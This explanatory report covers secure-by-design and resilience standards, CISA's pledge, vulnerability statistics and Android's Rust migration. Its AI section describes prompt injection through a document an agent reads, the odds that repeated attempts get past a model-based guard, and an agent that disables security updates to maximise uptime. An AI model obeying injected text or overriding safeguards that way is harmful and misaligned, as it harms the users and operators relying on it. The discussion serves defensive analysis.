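# Secure-by-design and resilient-by-design standards for AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them

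## What secure by design and resilient by design mean

A computer system is secure by design if its maker removes or contains foreseeable weaknesses before release instead of leaving users to deal with them. It is resilient by design if it can keep its essential functions going, or restore them quickly, during and after a failure or an attack. Phone software, industrial control systems and EU product law all rely on some version of these principles, and since 2023 governments have been asking AI companies to follow them too. The principles may not carry over to AI, because although a hosted AI service consists mostly of ordinary software and machinery, its central component is a model whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules someone wrote.

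### The definitions and what they exclude

*Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023) defines a secure-by-design product as one "built in a way that reasonably protects against malicious cyber actors" who want access to devices, data or connected infrastructure. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance for software makers with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. Taken alone, the definition would let almost any vendor claim the label, because "reasonably" is vague. CISA makes the idea somewhat more concrete by observing that many vulnerabilities come from a fairly small set of root causes. A maker who removes a root cause removes a whole vulnerability class, meaning every flaw of that kind, including the ones nobody has found yet.

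SQL injection is a good example. A vulnerable website builds a database command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed, so a visitor who types a piece of a command can make the database run it. Programmers can look for such places one at a time, or they can use parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately so that the text never runs as a command. CISA recommends parameterised queries, along with programming languages that rule out memory errors. It considers techniques that only make memory errors harder to exploit helpful for old code but insufficient to count as secure by design.

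Secure by default is a narrower idea. It means that a product is safe as delivered, with no extra setup or charge. CISA compares this to the seatbelts in every new car. A database that ships with excellent access controls switched off may be well designed, but it isn't secure by default.

Secure by design and resilient by design both aim to reduce the need for patches by making whole kinds of flaws impossible, or at least harmless. Under patching, the maker ships the product, somebody finds a flaw, the maker writes a fix for that flaw, and customers install it at their own expense. CISA calls this a vicious cycle, though it admits that secure-by-design products "will continue to suffer vulnerabilities".

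Compliance is harder to tell apart from security, because the two often look alike from outside. A standard lists controls, which are single safeguards that an auditor can check, and a company complies when it has the required ones. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that a secure system aims to prevent all unauthorised use. This is a negative requirement, and proving it would mean showing that the designers had anticipated every possible threat. No finite list of checks can show that. An audit therefore gives some evidence of security, but a company can pass one with a product that has many vulnerabilities in areas the standard does not cover.

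### Four principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder said that nobody, themselves included, had a complete method for excluding flaws from large systems. They offered eight principles, drawn from experience, that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. Four of them matter most for the consequences of the definitions above.

Least privilege means giving each program and user only the permissions the job requires, as under the military's need-to-know rule. Fail-safe defaults means that the system denies access unless a rule permits it. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in. Denying access by default makes errors easier to notice, because a mistake in a list of permitted people usually locks out someone who then complains, while a mistake in a list of banned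 people lets someone in and may go unnoticed for a long time.

Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. If a manager withdraws a clerk's access to the payroll at noon, the clerk's request at 12:01 must fail, even though the same request succeeded at nine. Economy of mechanism means keeping the protection mechanisms small and simple. Ordinary use rarely reveals unwanted paths into a system, so reviewers have to find them by inspecting the code line by line, which is impractical for a large, complex design. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a supervisor program that protects itself with the same hardware that keeps users apart, instead of adding a second mechanism.

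Smith found that least privilege became a staple of security practice, while two of the other principles, simplicity and complete mediation, "failed to thrive". This is perhaps because checking every request slows a system down and keeping it simple means leaving out features. Saltzer and Schroeder treated the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. They saw a violation as a sign of possible trouble that the designer should investigate.

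Most of this concerns who may read or change information. Saltzer and Schroeder also recognised another kind of violation, denial of use, in which an intruder stops rightful users from accessing their own system. One of their examples is firing a bullet into the computer, which access rules do little to prevent.

### The four goals of resilience

NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (2021), volume 2 of the US standards institute's Special Publication 800-160, sets four goals for resilience: anticipate, withstand, recover and adapt. Its assumptions are more pessimistic than those of the secure-by-design guidance. NIST assumes that the attacker will get in and stay for a long time, perhaps without ever being detected.

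The goals are easiest to follow in a physical plant, such as the water treatment works that PCAST, the US president's science advisers, uses as an example in *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024). Anticipating means having plans ready and knowing in advance how well the plant runs without some of its computers. Withstanding means continuing to deliver clean water when sensors or networks fail, by hand if necessary. NIST points out that this does not require anyone to have detected an attack. Recovering means restoring the normal controls, and the hard part is making sure they can be trusted, because an intruder can use the confusion to gain a new foothold. Adapting means changing the plant or its procedures as threats and technology change.

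CISA defines resilience as holding "regardless of cause", and twelve of NIST's fourteen resilience techniques work against floods and faults as well as against attackers. Resilience depends on somebody deciding beforehand which functions are essential. PCAST wanted minimum levels of delivery for critical services, which operators can test by turning something off and checking whether, for example, the water still flows. There is no comparable test for "reasonably protects". PCAST cites Colonial Pipeline as an example of a system that lacked resilience. In 2021, ransomware hit its billing systems, and the otherwise working pipeline shut down for long enough to cause fuel shortages along the US East Coast.

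### Two hard cases

A system can be strong on security and weak on resilience, or the reverse. Suppose a company keeps its secret designs on a machine with an air gap, meaning no connection to any outside network. The designs are well protected, but the backups are old, and rebuilding the machine after a fire would take two months. The air gap doesn't show that the machine is secure by design, because the owner added it, and the software behind it may have many flaws that the maker never removed. Saltzer and Schroeder class barbed wire fences and contracts as external mechanisms that can stand in for protection inside the computer, and an air gap added by the owner belongs in the same category. If the maker had built the isolation into the product, it would be evidence that the product is secure by design.

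The machine is also not resilient if anyone needs the designs within those two months. If nobody does, the slow rebuild may be acceptable, since NIST only asks for resilience in proportion to how critical a system is. The air-gapped machine has isolation but lacks recovery, which CI Fortify, a 2026 programme of guidance for operators of critical infrastructure, treats as a separate capability. SecurityWeek reported that isolation should let an operator sustain essential services for weeks or even months while cut off, and that recovery, for when isolation fails, takes documentation, current backups and regular rehearsals.

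The opposite system is an AI model whose owner keeps copies in twelve data centres. Each added site makes losing the service less likely but theft more likely, because the service can run from any surviving copy and a thief needs only one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each site has a 1% chance per year of having its copy stolen and a 1% chance of burning down, all independently. The chance that at least one copy is stolen in a year is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%, while the chance that all twelve sites burn down is 0.01¹², which is practically zero.

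Restoring the service also does nothing about the theft. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a case where it is enough to know that a secret has leaked, because an army that learns its battle plan was stolen can make the plan worthless by drawing up another. A stolen model, however, keeps working after its owner trains a new one. NIST's definition of redundancy accounts for this problem by requiring multiple "protected" instances of a critical resource. NIST also wants systems to be "securely resilient", meaning that they stay secure while failing over and recovering. Twelve copies would not qualify if only one site were well guarded. Even equal protection at every site would leave some conflict between security and resilience, and NIST accepts that its techniques can conflict and that engineers have to make trade-offs. The right trade-offs depend on the threat model, which states what the designers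 are protecting, against whom, and what resources they assume the attacker has.

### One request through a hosted AI system

A hosted AI service runs a model on the provider's machines and lets customers use it over a network. Suppose an office assistant uses such a service, and an employee asks the assistant to add up last month's invoices from one supplier.

The assistant's software combines the question with standing instructions from the company that made the assistant, and sends the text over an encrypted connection to the provider's gateway. The gateway checks the key that identifies the customer, enforces usage limits, and routes the request to a machine with room for it. An inference server, the software that loads a model and answers requests, runs on that machine. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and typically processes it in a batch with other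 requests, which may come from different customers, to keep the hardware busy. This sharing conflicts with another of the 1975 principles, least common mechanism, because every mechanism that several users depend on is a possible channel between them.

AI accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs that specialise in training and running models, do the arithmetic. Their memory holds the model weights, the numbers learned in training. The server loads the weights from storage when it starts, so a running service normally has one copy at rest and another in use. Anyone who obtains a usable copy can run the model elsewhere, which makes theft of weights a main concern for AI data centres. The accelerator uses the tokens and the weights to compute a probability for each possible next token. The server picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the output is complete.

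For the invoices, the model first outputs a request to search the company's files. It cannot search anything itself, so ordinary software reads the request, runs the search tool and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. A system that takes actions in this way to pursue a goal is an agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with CISA and four other agencies, lists an agent's parts as the language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows, and warns that every component gives attackers another way in. For example, an invoice might contain a prompt injection, which is text that the model follows as if its user had written it.

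All of this depends on the building's power and cooling, so a failed pump can stop the service just as a failed server can. Operational technology, the general name for computers that monitor and run physical equipment, controls the power and cooling.

The old principles are easy to apply to most of these parts but harder to apply to the model. The gateway can check every request, the search tool can be limited to files the employee may read, and a second site can take over when the cooling fails.

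### Is AI an exception?

CISA holds that AI, like other software, must be secure by design. Later in 2023, two of its officials, Lai and Spring, wrote in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that "AI is a type of software system" and that the mysticism around it obscures this. They argued that AI makers should therefore do what other software makers should do. Programs that open model files should guard against hidden code and use memory-safe languages. AI flaws should get public identifiers, as other software flaws do, and the lists of components that come with software should include models and their data. That October, CISA (2023) extended its secure-by-design guidance to makers of AI systems and models, and a voluntary pledge for software companies followed.

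Lai and Spring concede that some problems are specific to AI, such as inputs that trick a vision system into missing an object. But they say these problems are primarily important if the rest of the system is already secure. An attacker who wants to change a model's output can craft a deceptive input, but can also break into the server through a known vulnerability and change whatever they like. So the ordinary vulnerabilities should be fixed first. This is a claim about where attacks come from, and evidence could show it to be wrong.

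The case against relying on a model's training for security is that training can't guarantee what the model will do. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares a model with the no-execute bit, a hardware feature that marks parts of memory as data so that the processor never runs them as code. Designers can rely on the bit because it works every time. A model trained never to do something will still do it with some probability, which varies with the input and the context. If a model used as a guard refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of getting through at least once. With 300 attempts, the chance is about 95%. Real attackers do better than this because they can search for inputs that work. More training may raise the refusal rate, but it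 differs from an ordinary software patch, where a programmer replaces the faulty line and can sometimes prove that the fault is gone.

An agent's permissions are also hard to specify in advance. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can state which permissions it needs, and a reviewer can check that claim against the code. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent whose user tells it to comment on one issue in a software project and, a minute later, to summarise that issue. The two tasks need different permissions, and nobody knows which ones until the user types the request. There is also no fixed program to analyse. The SQL remedy of keeping instructions and data in separate channels fails for a related reason. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, explains that a language model does not inherently distinguish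 instructions from data.

This disagreement is limited. Christodorescu and colleagues would keep the 1975 principles. They want fixed, predictable checks outside the model, and they doubt that anyone can build provable defences on the model itself. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, argue for applying five decades of such principles to agents. The agencies have also moved a little closer to Christodorescu and colleagues. In the 2026 guidance, they still hold that AI systems "are fundamentally IT systems" and belong within existing security frameworks, but they also warn of behaviour that even a system's creators did not foresee, such as an agent that disables security updates because its task was to maximise uptime. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and, until standards mature, to plan for unexpected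 behaviour by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive.

That advice is sensible, but it is addressed to customers, and secure by design was meant to take the burden off them. If the maker of an agent cannot remove a weakness, it can still contain it, which counts under the definition. But an agent is useful because it can read things and act on them, and a tightly contained agent does less of both. It remains unclear whether attackers mostly come in through the ordinary parts of AI systems, as Lai and Spring's argument would suggest, or through the model. It is also unclear whether makers can contain a model they cannot fully specify and still have a product that people want to use.

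## The US Secure by Design campaign and its voluntary pledge

CISA had no authority to make software companies build safer products, so it tried to persuade them. It published guidance in April 2023, revised it that October, and announced a pledge with seven goals in May 2024. Hundreds of companies signed, but it is hard to tell whether their products became safer as a result. The two officials who led the campaign have since left the government and started a nonprofit with the same aim.

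### What CISA asked of companies

Part of the case for moving the burden to makers is that they can do the work more cheaply. If a maker sells a flawed product to 10,000 companies, 10,000 IT departments have to install a patch for a flaw that one team could have removed before release, and attackers can break into the companies that are slow to patch. CISA points out that these departments are often overloaded. It accepts that building security in may raise a maker's development costs, but expects the maker to save on maintenance and patching later. In this example, however, most of the savings go to the customers, which helps explain why makers hadn't made the change on their own.

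CISA organised its advice under three principles, which GovCIO Media's *Inside CISA's 'Secure by Design' Framework* lists in short form: take ownership of customer security outcomes, embrace radical transparency and accountability, and lead from the top.

Taking ownership means that a company judges its work by what happens to its customers. If many customers leave an important protection switched off, the maker should switch it on by default in the next version rather than write a longer manual. CISA also wants products to warn customers of the risk when they move away from the safe settings.

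Transparency means publishing information that companies usually keep private, such as how many customers use strong login methods, and keeping full public records of flaws. The standard record is a CVE, a numbered entry in an international catalogue of known vulnerabilities. CISA wants every CVE to state the flaw's root cause using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of weakness types. Researchers can then see which mistakes recur across the industry. CISA warns against treating a high number of CVEs as a bad sign, because a company that searches harder for flaws will report more of them.

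The principle about leadership is needed because following the other two can mean delaying a launch or paying to rewrite old code in a safer programming language, which a chief executive can approve but a security engineer can't. CISA therefore recommended regular meetings on security with top executives, promotion criteria that reward secure work, and a written roadmap for bringing existing products into line with the principles. It also wanted executives to check whether security spending helps customers, for example by reducing configuration errors.

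The October revision explained more fully how to put the principles into practice. Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) reported that the guidance was voluntary but that people saw it as a step towards the Biden administration's larger goal of making software companies legally liable for vulnerabilities in their products. That prospect gave companies reason to cooperate but also to be wary of what they put in writing.

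### The seven goals of the pledge

CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* covers software sold to organisations, including cloud services, and leaves out consumer products and physical devices. A company that signs promises to make a good-faith effort to work towards seven goals over the following year. It chooses its own methods and may start with only some of its products.

| Goal | What the company works towards | One way to show progress |
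|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | More customers logging in with a second proof of identity, or a safer replacement for passwords | Publish the share of ordinary users and administrators who use it, over time |
| Default passwords | Fewer products that arrive with the same password on every copy | Publish the number of products that still have one |
| Vulnerability classes | A significant reduction in at least one whole class | Publish an analysis of the root causes of the company's CVEs over time |
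| Security patches | More customers running patched versions | Publish the percentage of users on each version |
| Disclosure policy | A public policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws without fear of a lawsuit | Publish the policy in a machine-readable file that researchers can find |
| CVE records | Prompt, accurate records of serious flaws | Fill in the weakness type and affected product in every record |
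| Evidence of intrusions | Customers who can find out what an intruder did | Document which logs customers get and how long the company keeps them |

The goals differ in how much a company has to change. For the disclosure policy, a company only has to publish a document within the year. Replacing default passwords takes more work, but the remedy is well known. When every copy of a product has the same password, anyone who learns it can try it on the others. To prevent this, the maker can give each copy a random password or require the customer to set one during installation.

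The goal of reducing vulnerability classes comes closest to the definition of secure by design, because it removes the causes of vulnerabilities. It is also the goal for which one year is least adequate to judge progress. CISA reasonably notes that a company working on a class may report more CVEs in the short run. A rising count during the pledge year could therefore reflect either success or failure, and only a longer record can show which.

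Several of the suggested measures are also quite weak. For most of the goals, a company can demonstrate progress by publishing a blog post that describes its actions. A post about encouraging administrators to use multi-factor authentication, for example, gives readers much less information about how exposed customers are than the share of administrators who use it.

### What the signers' reports can show

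CISA was good at getting companies to sign the pledge, and the number of signatories grew quickly. ITPro's *Software vendors are flocking to CISA's Secure by Design Pledge* reported that around 70 companies signed in the first round in May 2024, including Microsoft, AWS, IBM and HP, and that more than 180 had signed some time later. By the time the campaign's leaders left in 2025, more than 250 had signed, according to Cybersecurity Dive, which called this the programme's biggest accomplishment.

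CISA's website also links to progress reports from the signers. These can show that a particular company changed a particular product, which is useful to prospective buyers, but they are poor evidence that the pledge caused the change. Under the pledge, a company that makes measurable progress should document it publicly, while a company that makes none is only encouraged to tell CISA about its difficulties and to publish its approach. The public reports will therefore tend to contain the successes. CISA neither enforces the pledge nor verifies that companies keep it.

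The signers are also unlikely to be typical. Signing is easiest for companies that already meet most of the goals, and CISA welcomed these companies and asked them to describe publicly what they already do. Some of the improvements would have happened anyway, because customers were demanding them or companies were preparing for laws such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which makes similar measures mandatory.

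A comparison group would help show how much of a signer's reported progress is due to the pledge. Suppose, for illustration, that a signer reports that the share of its customers using multi-factor authentication rose from 40% to 60% in a year. If the share at similar companies that didn't sign rose from 40% to 55%, only 5 of the signer's 20 percentage points could plausibly be due to the pledge. Even those 5 points might arise because signers already cared more about security. A better estimate would require the same figures from both groups for several years before and after the signing, and companies have little reason to give these to outside researchers.

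### The 2026 Vulnerability Review

In August 2026, CISA published a review of vulnerabilities from October 2023 to September 2025 (US government fiscal years 2024 and 2025). In its announcement, reproduced in NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*, CISA describes the review as a baseline from before AI-enabled vulnerability discovery becomes more widespread.

The review draws on the general catalogue of CVEs and on CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which contains only flaws that CISA has confirmed attackers are using. *What CISA's FY2024-2025 Vulnerability Review Means for Runtime Security* (Gale, 2026) reports that the number of CVE records CISA analysed more than doubled, from 14,234 in fiscal year 2024 to 30,517 in fiscal year 2025, while the KEV catalogue grew by 20%, from 1,185 entries to 1,422. Gale writes for Oligo, which sells tools for detecting attacks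 on running software, but the figures are CISA's.

CISA's main finding is that attackers keep using the same few types of mistake. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that 41.5% of KEV entries map to "stubborn weaknesses". MITRE, which maintains the weakness catalogue, uses this term for types that have appeared nearly every year since 2019 on its annual list of the 25 most dangerous. According to Gale, the most frequent type overall is improper input validation, in which a program accepts data without checking that it has the expected form. CISA's own testers also found this weakness to be their best way into the organisations they assessed, two years running.

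News reports differ on what the 41.5% refers to. Lagonsin (2026), in *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits*, ties it to "unforgivable" weaknesses, a label from a 2007 MITRE report for mistakes that are well documented, obvious to attack and trivial to exploit. Help Net Security and Gale distinguish these from stubborn weaknesses. They report that the 41.5% covers the stubborn ones, and that the 2007 label applies to three of today's ten most common types. Their reading is probably correct, and it makes the finding somewhat less damning, since a weakness can be common for years without being trivial to avoid.

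The finding supports CISA's diagnosis, because removing a few classes of flaw would achieve little if exploited flaws were spread evenly over hundreds of unrelated causes. It is less informative about the campaign's effect. MITRE's list is meant to contain the most dangerous weaknesses, so one would expect it to account for a large share of real attacks in any year. A better test of the campaign is whether that share falls, especially in products designed after their makers signed the pledge.

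The KEV catalogue also changes slowly, because its entries accumulate and attackers use old flaws. SecurityWeek (2026) reported that 94 of the vulnerabilities CISA added in 2025 had been public since 2024 or earlier. The oldest was a Microsoft Office flaw from 2007, which a pledge signed in 2024 could not have prevented. Companies that signed in May 2024 had only sixteen months before the review period ended, which is short compared with the life of most business software.

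The catalogue still shows no sign of rapid improvement. CISA added 187 vulnerabilities to it in 2023, 185 in 2024 and 245 in 2025, which is about 32% above the average of the previous two years. Some of that rise might come from better detection. The security firm VulnCheck, which keeps its own list, found evidence of exploitation for 884 vulnerabilities in 2025, so CISA's additions depend heavily on what the agency manages to confirm. The campaign probably hasn't produced a large, fast benefit, though it could have produced a small or slow one that these numbers don't show.

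The review also exposes a weakness in the pledge. Signers can choose which vulnerability class to reduce, and one of CISA's three examples is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in another visitor's browser. Sachin Kode, a security executive quoted by Lagonsin, notes that this flaw is very common in the general records but ranks near the bottom among those that attackers exploit. Memory errors and command injection, where an attacker gets a server to run their commands, rank much higher among exploited flaws. A signer could therefore eliminate cross-site scripting and meet the goal in full, yet do little to reduce successful attacks. Letting companies choose probably made the pledge easier to sign, but steering them towards the classes that attackers use most would have been better.

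### The dispute over voluntary commitments

Software companies complained that the campaign amounted to regulation. Cybersecurity Dive reported that companies accused CISA of overstepping and that executives pushed back against its original plan for the pledge, which had firmer commitments than the final version. In March 2025, the software trade group BSA asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", though it did not name the campaign.

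This complaint has some merit. A public list of signers puts pressure on every company that isn't on it, and a company might reasonably fear that a voluntary goal will later become a legal standard. A pledge also lets an agency avoid proposing a rule and taking comments on it, as it normally must to impose duties. But the final text is not legally binding, lets companies choose their methods and has no penalty for failure, so it seems unlikely to impose a heavy regulatory burden.

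Other critics say the pledge achieved too little because it was voluntary. Help Net Security wrote that years of voluntary pledges had "underdelivered" and that CISA's review did not address why. The article's explanation is mostly economic. Removing memory errors often means rewriting large amounts of code over several years, and vendors resist "owning security outcomes" when the phrase hints at legal liability. Kode also blames incentives. He argues that the industry has long known how to prevent command injection but still puts speed to market and demand for new features first.

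The campaign's defenders replied mainly with their own judgments of its effect. Bob Lord, who co-led it, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had created real momentum in the industry towards safer products. Ari Schwartz, a former White House cybersecurity official, said everyone was safer because of it. Both may be right, but neither offered measurements, and both had reasons to speak well of the campaign.

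CISA's better argument was that customers could supply the pressure that the law did not. In a separate statement, it compared software to cars, whose safety improved only once the public demanded it. To help software buyers make similar demands, CISA published questions for them to ask vendors, such as which vulnerability classes the vendor has eliminated and whether the basic product includes security logs. The history of cars is less encouraging than CISA suggests, because public demand for seatbelts in the United States worked largely through legislation, and federal rules required them in new cars from 1968. Customers also differ in leverage, since a large bank can write security terms into a contract but a dental practice usually has to accept whatever the vendor offers.

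### Federal purchasing and the end of the original team

The US government is a very large software buyer, and for a few years it used its contracts to push for secure development. In 2022, the White House budget office told agencies in memorandum M-22-18 to use only software whose makers attested that they followed NIST's secure development practices. The makers vouched for themselves, but unlike signers of the pledge, they risked legal penalties if they lied. An executive order that President Biden signed in January 2025 would have had CISA check the evidence behind the attestations, but President Trump dropped that plan in a June 2025 order. In January 2026, the budget office rescinded the 2022 memorandum and let each agency decide what assurance to ask for.

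The campaign lost its staff over the same period. Jack Cable, one of its three senior advisers, left CISA at the end of the Biden administration. Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who led the initiative, accepted the Trump administration's deferred-resignation offer in 2025. CISA's acting director, Bridget Bean, told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency's approach would "evolve" but the agency remained committed to the principles. One person familiar with the project said CISA might renew the pledge but give it so few resources that it would effectively close.

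CISA has continued to invoke the initiative since then, when it announced the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) and again in the August 2026 review. But persuading hundreds of companies one at a time requires staff, and *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) described the agency in October 2026 as still recovering from major workforce cuts.

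Some of the work has moved to private organisations. In July 2026, two nonprofits, the Center for Internet Security and SAFECode, released a new version of a guide for assessing how software companies build their products. Center for Internet Security's *CIS and SAFECode Release Secure by Design v1.1* (2026) lists its six areas as secure design, secure development, default configuration, supply chain, code integrity and vulnerability repair. The guide turns NIST's practices into activities and names the documents and other records ("artifacts") that each activity should produce. For example, an assessor can ask to see a team's threat model to check whether the team considered likely attacks.

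This addresses one of the pledge's defects, because someone outside the company can inspect a record. The guide may also gain some force through formal standards, since Lipner, SAFECode's executive director, says it underlies a new software security standard from ETSI, a European standards body. However, records show mainly that a company followed a process. A team can produce a careful threat model and still ship a serious flaw, so the guide is best used with data on which products attackers break into. SAFECode is an association of software companies, which gives it practical knowledge but also an interest in standards that its members can meet.

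Lord and Zabierek returned to the problem by launching the Software Safety Institute on 9 November 2026. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, Zabierek and Lord (2026) say the industry's incentives reward speed to market over customer safety. They plan to measure the state of software security, change the market forces and policies that shape it, and raise public expectations of software makers. The emphasis on measurement and incentives suggests they no longer expect persuasion to be enough. In one of its first projects, the institute joined a response to NIST about the National Vulnerability Database, arguing that software makers should be accountable for the quality of records about their own flaws. Better records would make it easier to tell whether a future campaign is working.

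### The pledge and AI services

A company that sells organisations access to a hosted AI model is providing a cloud service, so it falls within the pledge's scope. Several of the goals are easy to apply to hosted models. The provider can require multi-factor authentication from anyone who creates access keys. It can give customers logs, so that the owner of the invoice assistant can see which files the assistant opened after reading a suspicious invoice. Patching is simpler than for software that customers install, because the provider can update its own servers.

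The goal on vulnerability classes fits AI systems less well. It works for the ordinary software around the model but not for prompt injection, which has no equivalent of the parameterised query that prevents SQL injection. Because signers choose the class, an AI company could report success against SQL injection while its agents remained open to prompt injection. None of the seven goals deals specifically with theft of model weights, and none requires a service to keep running when a data centre fails.

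Zabierek and Lord argue that AI tools are now finding flaws that have been in shipped code for years, and that these flaws belong to the same classes that topped the lists 20 years ago. They say advice to install updates faster "can't keep pace". Software makers can use the same tools. Lipner says that AI's role in finding and repairing vulnerabilities changed so much in nine months that the assessment guide needed new material on it. The guide recommends that companies test and review AI-written code as they would code written by people. If AI makes it easy to find and fix individual flaws before release, companies may feel less need to remove whole classes of flaws, at least until attackers' tools find the ones that theirs missed.

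## Android's move to memory-safe code

Since about 2019, Google has been moving new development on Android, its phone operating system, to programming languages that rule out memory errors. It has published figures on the results for several years, so Android is a good test of whether removing a whole class of vulnerabilities is worthwhile. The figures are impressive, but AI tools have since become very good at finding individual flaws, which raises the question of whether other companies still need to make the same change.

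### Memory errors and how Rust prevents them

A running program keeps its data in numbered memory cells. In C and C++, the languages used for much of the older system software, programmers have to keep track of those cells themselves. A mistake can cause a buffer overflow, in which the program writes past the end of the cells set aside for a piece of data. Suppose a photo app sets aside 16 cells for a caption and copies in whatever caption comes with the picture. If the caption has 20 characters, the last four overwrite the next four cells, which might hold the address of the code that the app will run next. An attacker who chooses those four characters carefully can take over the app.

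Another common memory error is the use-after-free. The app closes a photo and frees the memory that held it, but another part of the app still has the old address. When new data fills that memory, that part of the app treats the new data as if it were the photo.

Rust, the language Google chose as its alternative to C and C++, gives every piece of data one owner and frees the memory when the owner is finished with it. Other code can borrow the data temporarily, but the program won't compile if a borrower could outlast the owner, so this kind of use-after-free bug never reaches users.

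The compiler can't always rule out buffer overflows in advance, because it often can't determine how long a caption will be. In those cases it adds a check that stops the program if a write would go past the end of the buffer. An attacker may still be able to crash the app, but can't take it over this way.

Programmers can bypass some of these rules by marking a block of code "unsafe". They need to do this to control hardware directly or to call older code in C. Inside the block, the programmer must ensure that memory is used correctly.

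### Google's figures

Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019. Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* put the share at 35% for 2022, and Google (2024) put it at 24% for 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that it fell below 20% in 2025. Google does not appear to have published a share for 2026.

The share of memory flaws can fall because other flaws become more common, so the absolute numbers are more informative. Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024) reports 223 memory flaws in 2019 and a projected 36 in 2024. Combined with the shares, these numbers imply about 70 other flaws in 2019 and 114 in 2024. Since people were still finding many other flaws in Android, the drop in memory flaws probably didn't come from researchers losing interest.

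More recent totals are harder to interpret. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) describes a monthly update that patched more vulnerabilities than the earlier figures imply for all of 2024. The two counts may not cover the same components, and a total doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities were memory errors.

Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines, against about 1,000 per million for C and C++. The Rust estimate is based on one flaw in roughly five million lines. If flaws turn up independently, the standard 95% interval for one observed case runs from about 0.005 to 1.1 per million lines, and even the top of that range is about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++. Rust code is also younger, so more of its flaws may still be undiscovered. That could plausibly double or triple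 the estimate, but it could hardly explain a 900-fold difference.

The one flaw was a buffer overflow in unsafe Rust code in an image-reading library. Google caught it before public release. Android's memory allocator, which assigns memory to programs, had also made the flaw harmless by surrounding large blocks with inaccessible memory, so an overflow caused a crash instead of silent damage.

About 4% of Android's Rust code, or roughly 200,000 lines, is unsafe. If those lines were as flawed as C and C++ code, they would contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities, but Google has found one. Vander Stoep suggests this is because reviewers look harder at unsafe blocks and most of Rust's checks still apply inside them. Unsafe Rust therefore seems much less dangerous than its name suggests, though the compiler can't guarantee that it is correct.

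Secure design may have lowered development costs at Google, though CISA had expected it to raise them. Programmers had to undo medium and large changes about a quarter as often in Rust as in C++. Rust changes also spent about 25% less time in review.

### Why changing only the new code was enough

Google did not rewrite most of Android. In 2024, the majority of its code was still in memory-unsafe languages. The number of memory flaws fell anyway because most flaws are in new code, and old code loses its flaws as people find and fix them. If a piece of code starts with N₀ flaws, the number left after t years is roughly

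N(t) = N₀ · exp(−t/τ),

where τ is the average lifetime of a flaw. Google uses an average of 2.5 years, which means that half the flaws are gone after about 1.7 years. Five-year-old code then has exp(−2), or about 14%, of its original flaws. Alexopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, measured longer lifetimes in open-source software, and with their figures about 29% would remain.

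Rewriting five-year-old code in Rust therefore removes only about a seventh as many memory flaws per line as writing new code in Rust prevents, so it makes sense to start with the new code. Google simulated a codebase that doubles in size every six years and whose new development shifts to safe languages over ten years. Memory flaws fell sharply by the end, even though the amount of unsafe code had grown.

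Android's memory flaws fell further than this theory predicts. If Google had stopped writing unsafe code in 2019, an average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years would have cut the annual number of memory flaws from 223 to about 30 by 2024. Google projected 36 for that year, even though it had kept adding C++, and had added more C++ than Rust until about 2024. Google suggests that its parallel work on making the old code safer may explain the difference. If so, the safe languages account for much of the decline but not all of it.

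### What Google's data cannot prove

Google's comparison of Rust and C++ in Android was not randomized. Google compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers, which removes some obvious sources of bias. But teams may have used Rust for clean new components and C++ for changes to complicated old ones, which are more likely to cause problems. This could more easily explain the differences in rollbacks and review than the difference in flaw density, which is much larger.

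Google also decides what counts as a vulnerability. Li-Yates (2026), in *justafewbugs*, says that Google closed eight reports as duplicates or non-vulnerabilities and then fixed the flaws in shipped code. This is one researcher's account of a dispute that also involves unpaid rewards. Closing a true duplicate wouldn't affect the count, but dismissing real flaws would make it too low. To produce the trend, though, Google would have had to dismiss memory errors in particular, and increasingly often, which seems unlikely.

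### The case for finding flaws with AI instead

The best argument against redesign is that AI might make individual flaws easy to find and fix. Techzine reported that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, more than ten times as many as an earlier model had found in version 148. Shostack + Friends Blog quotes Anthropic as saying that another of its models helped patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because companies were fixing their own code. If every software maker could do this, spending years changing languages would look like a slow way to solve the problem.

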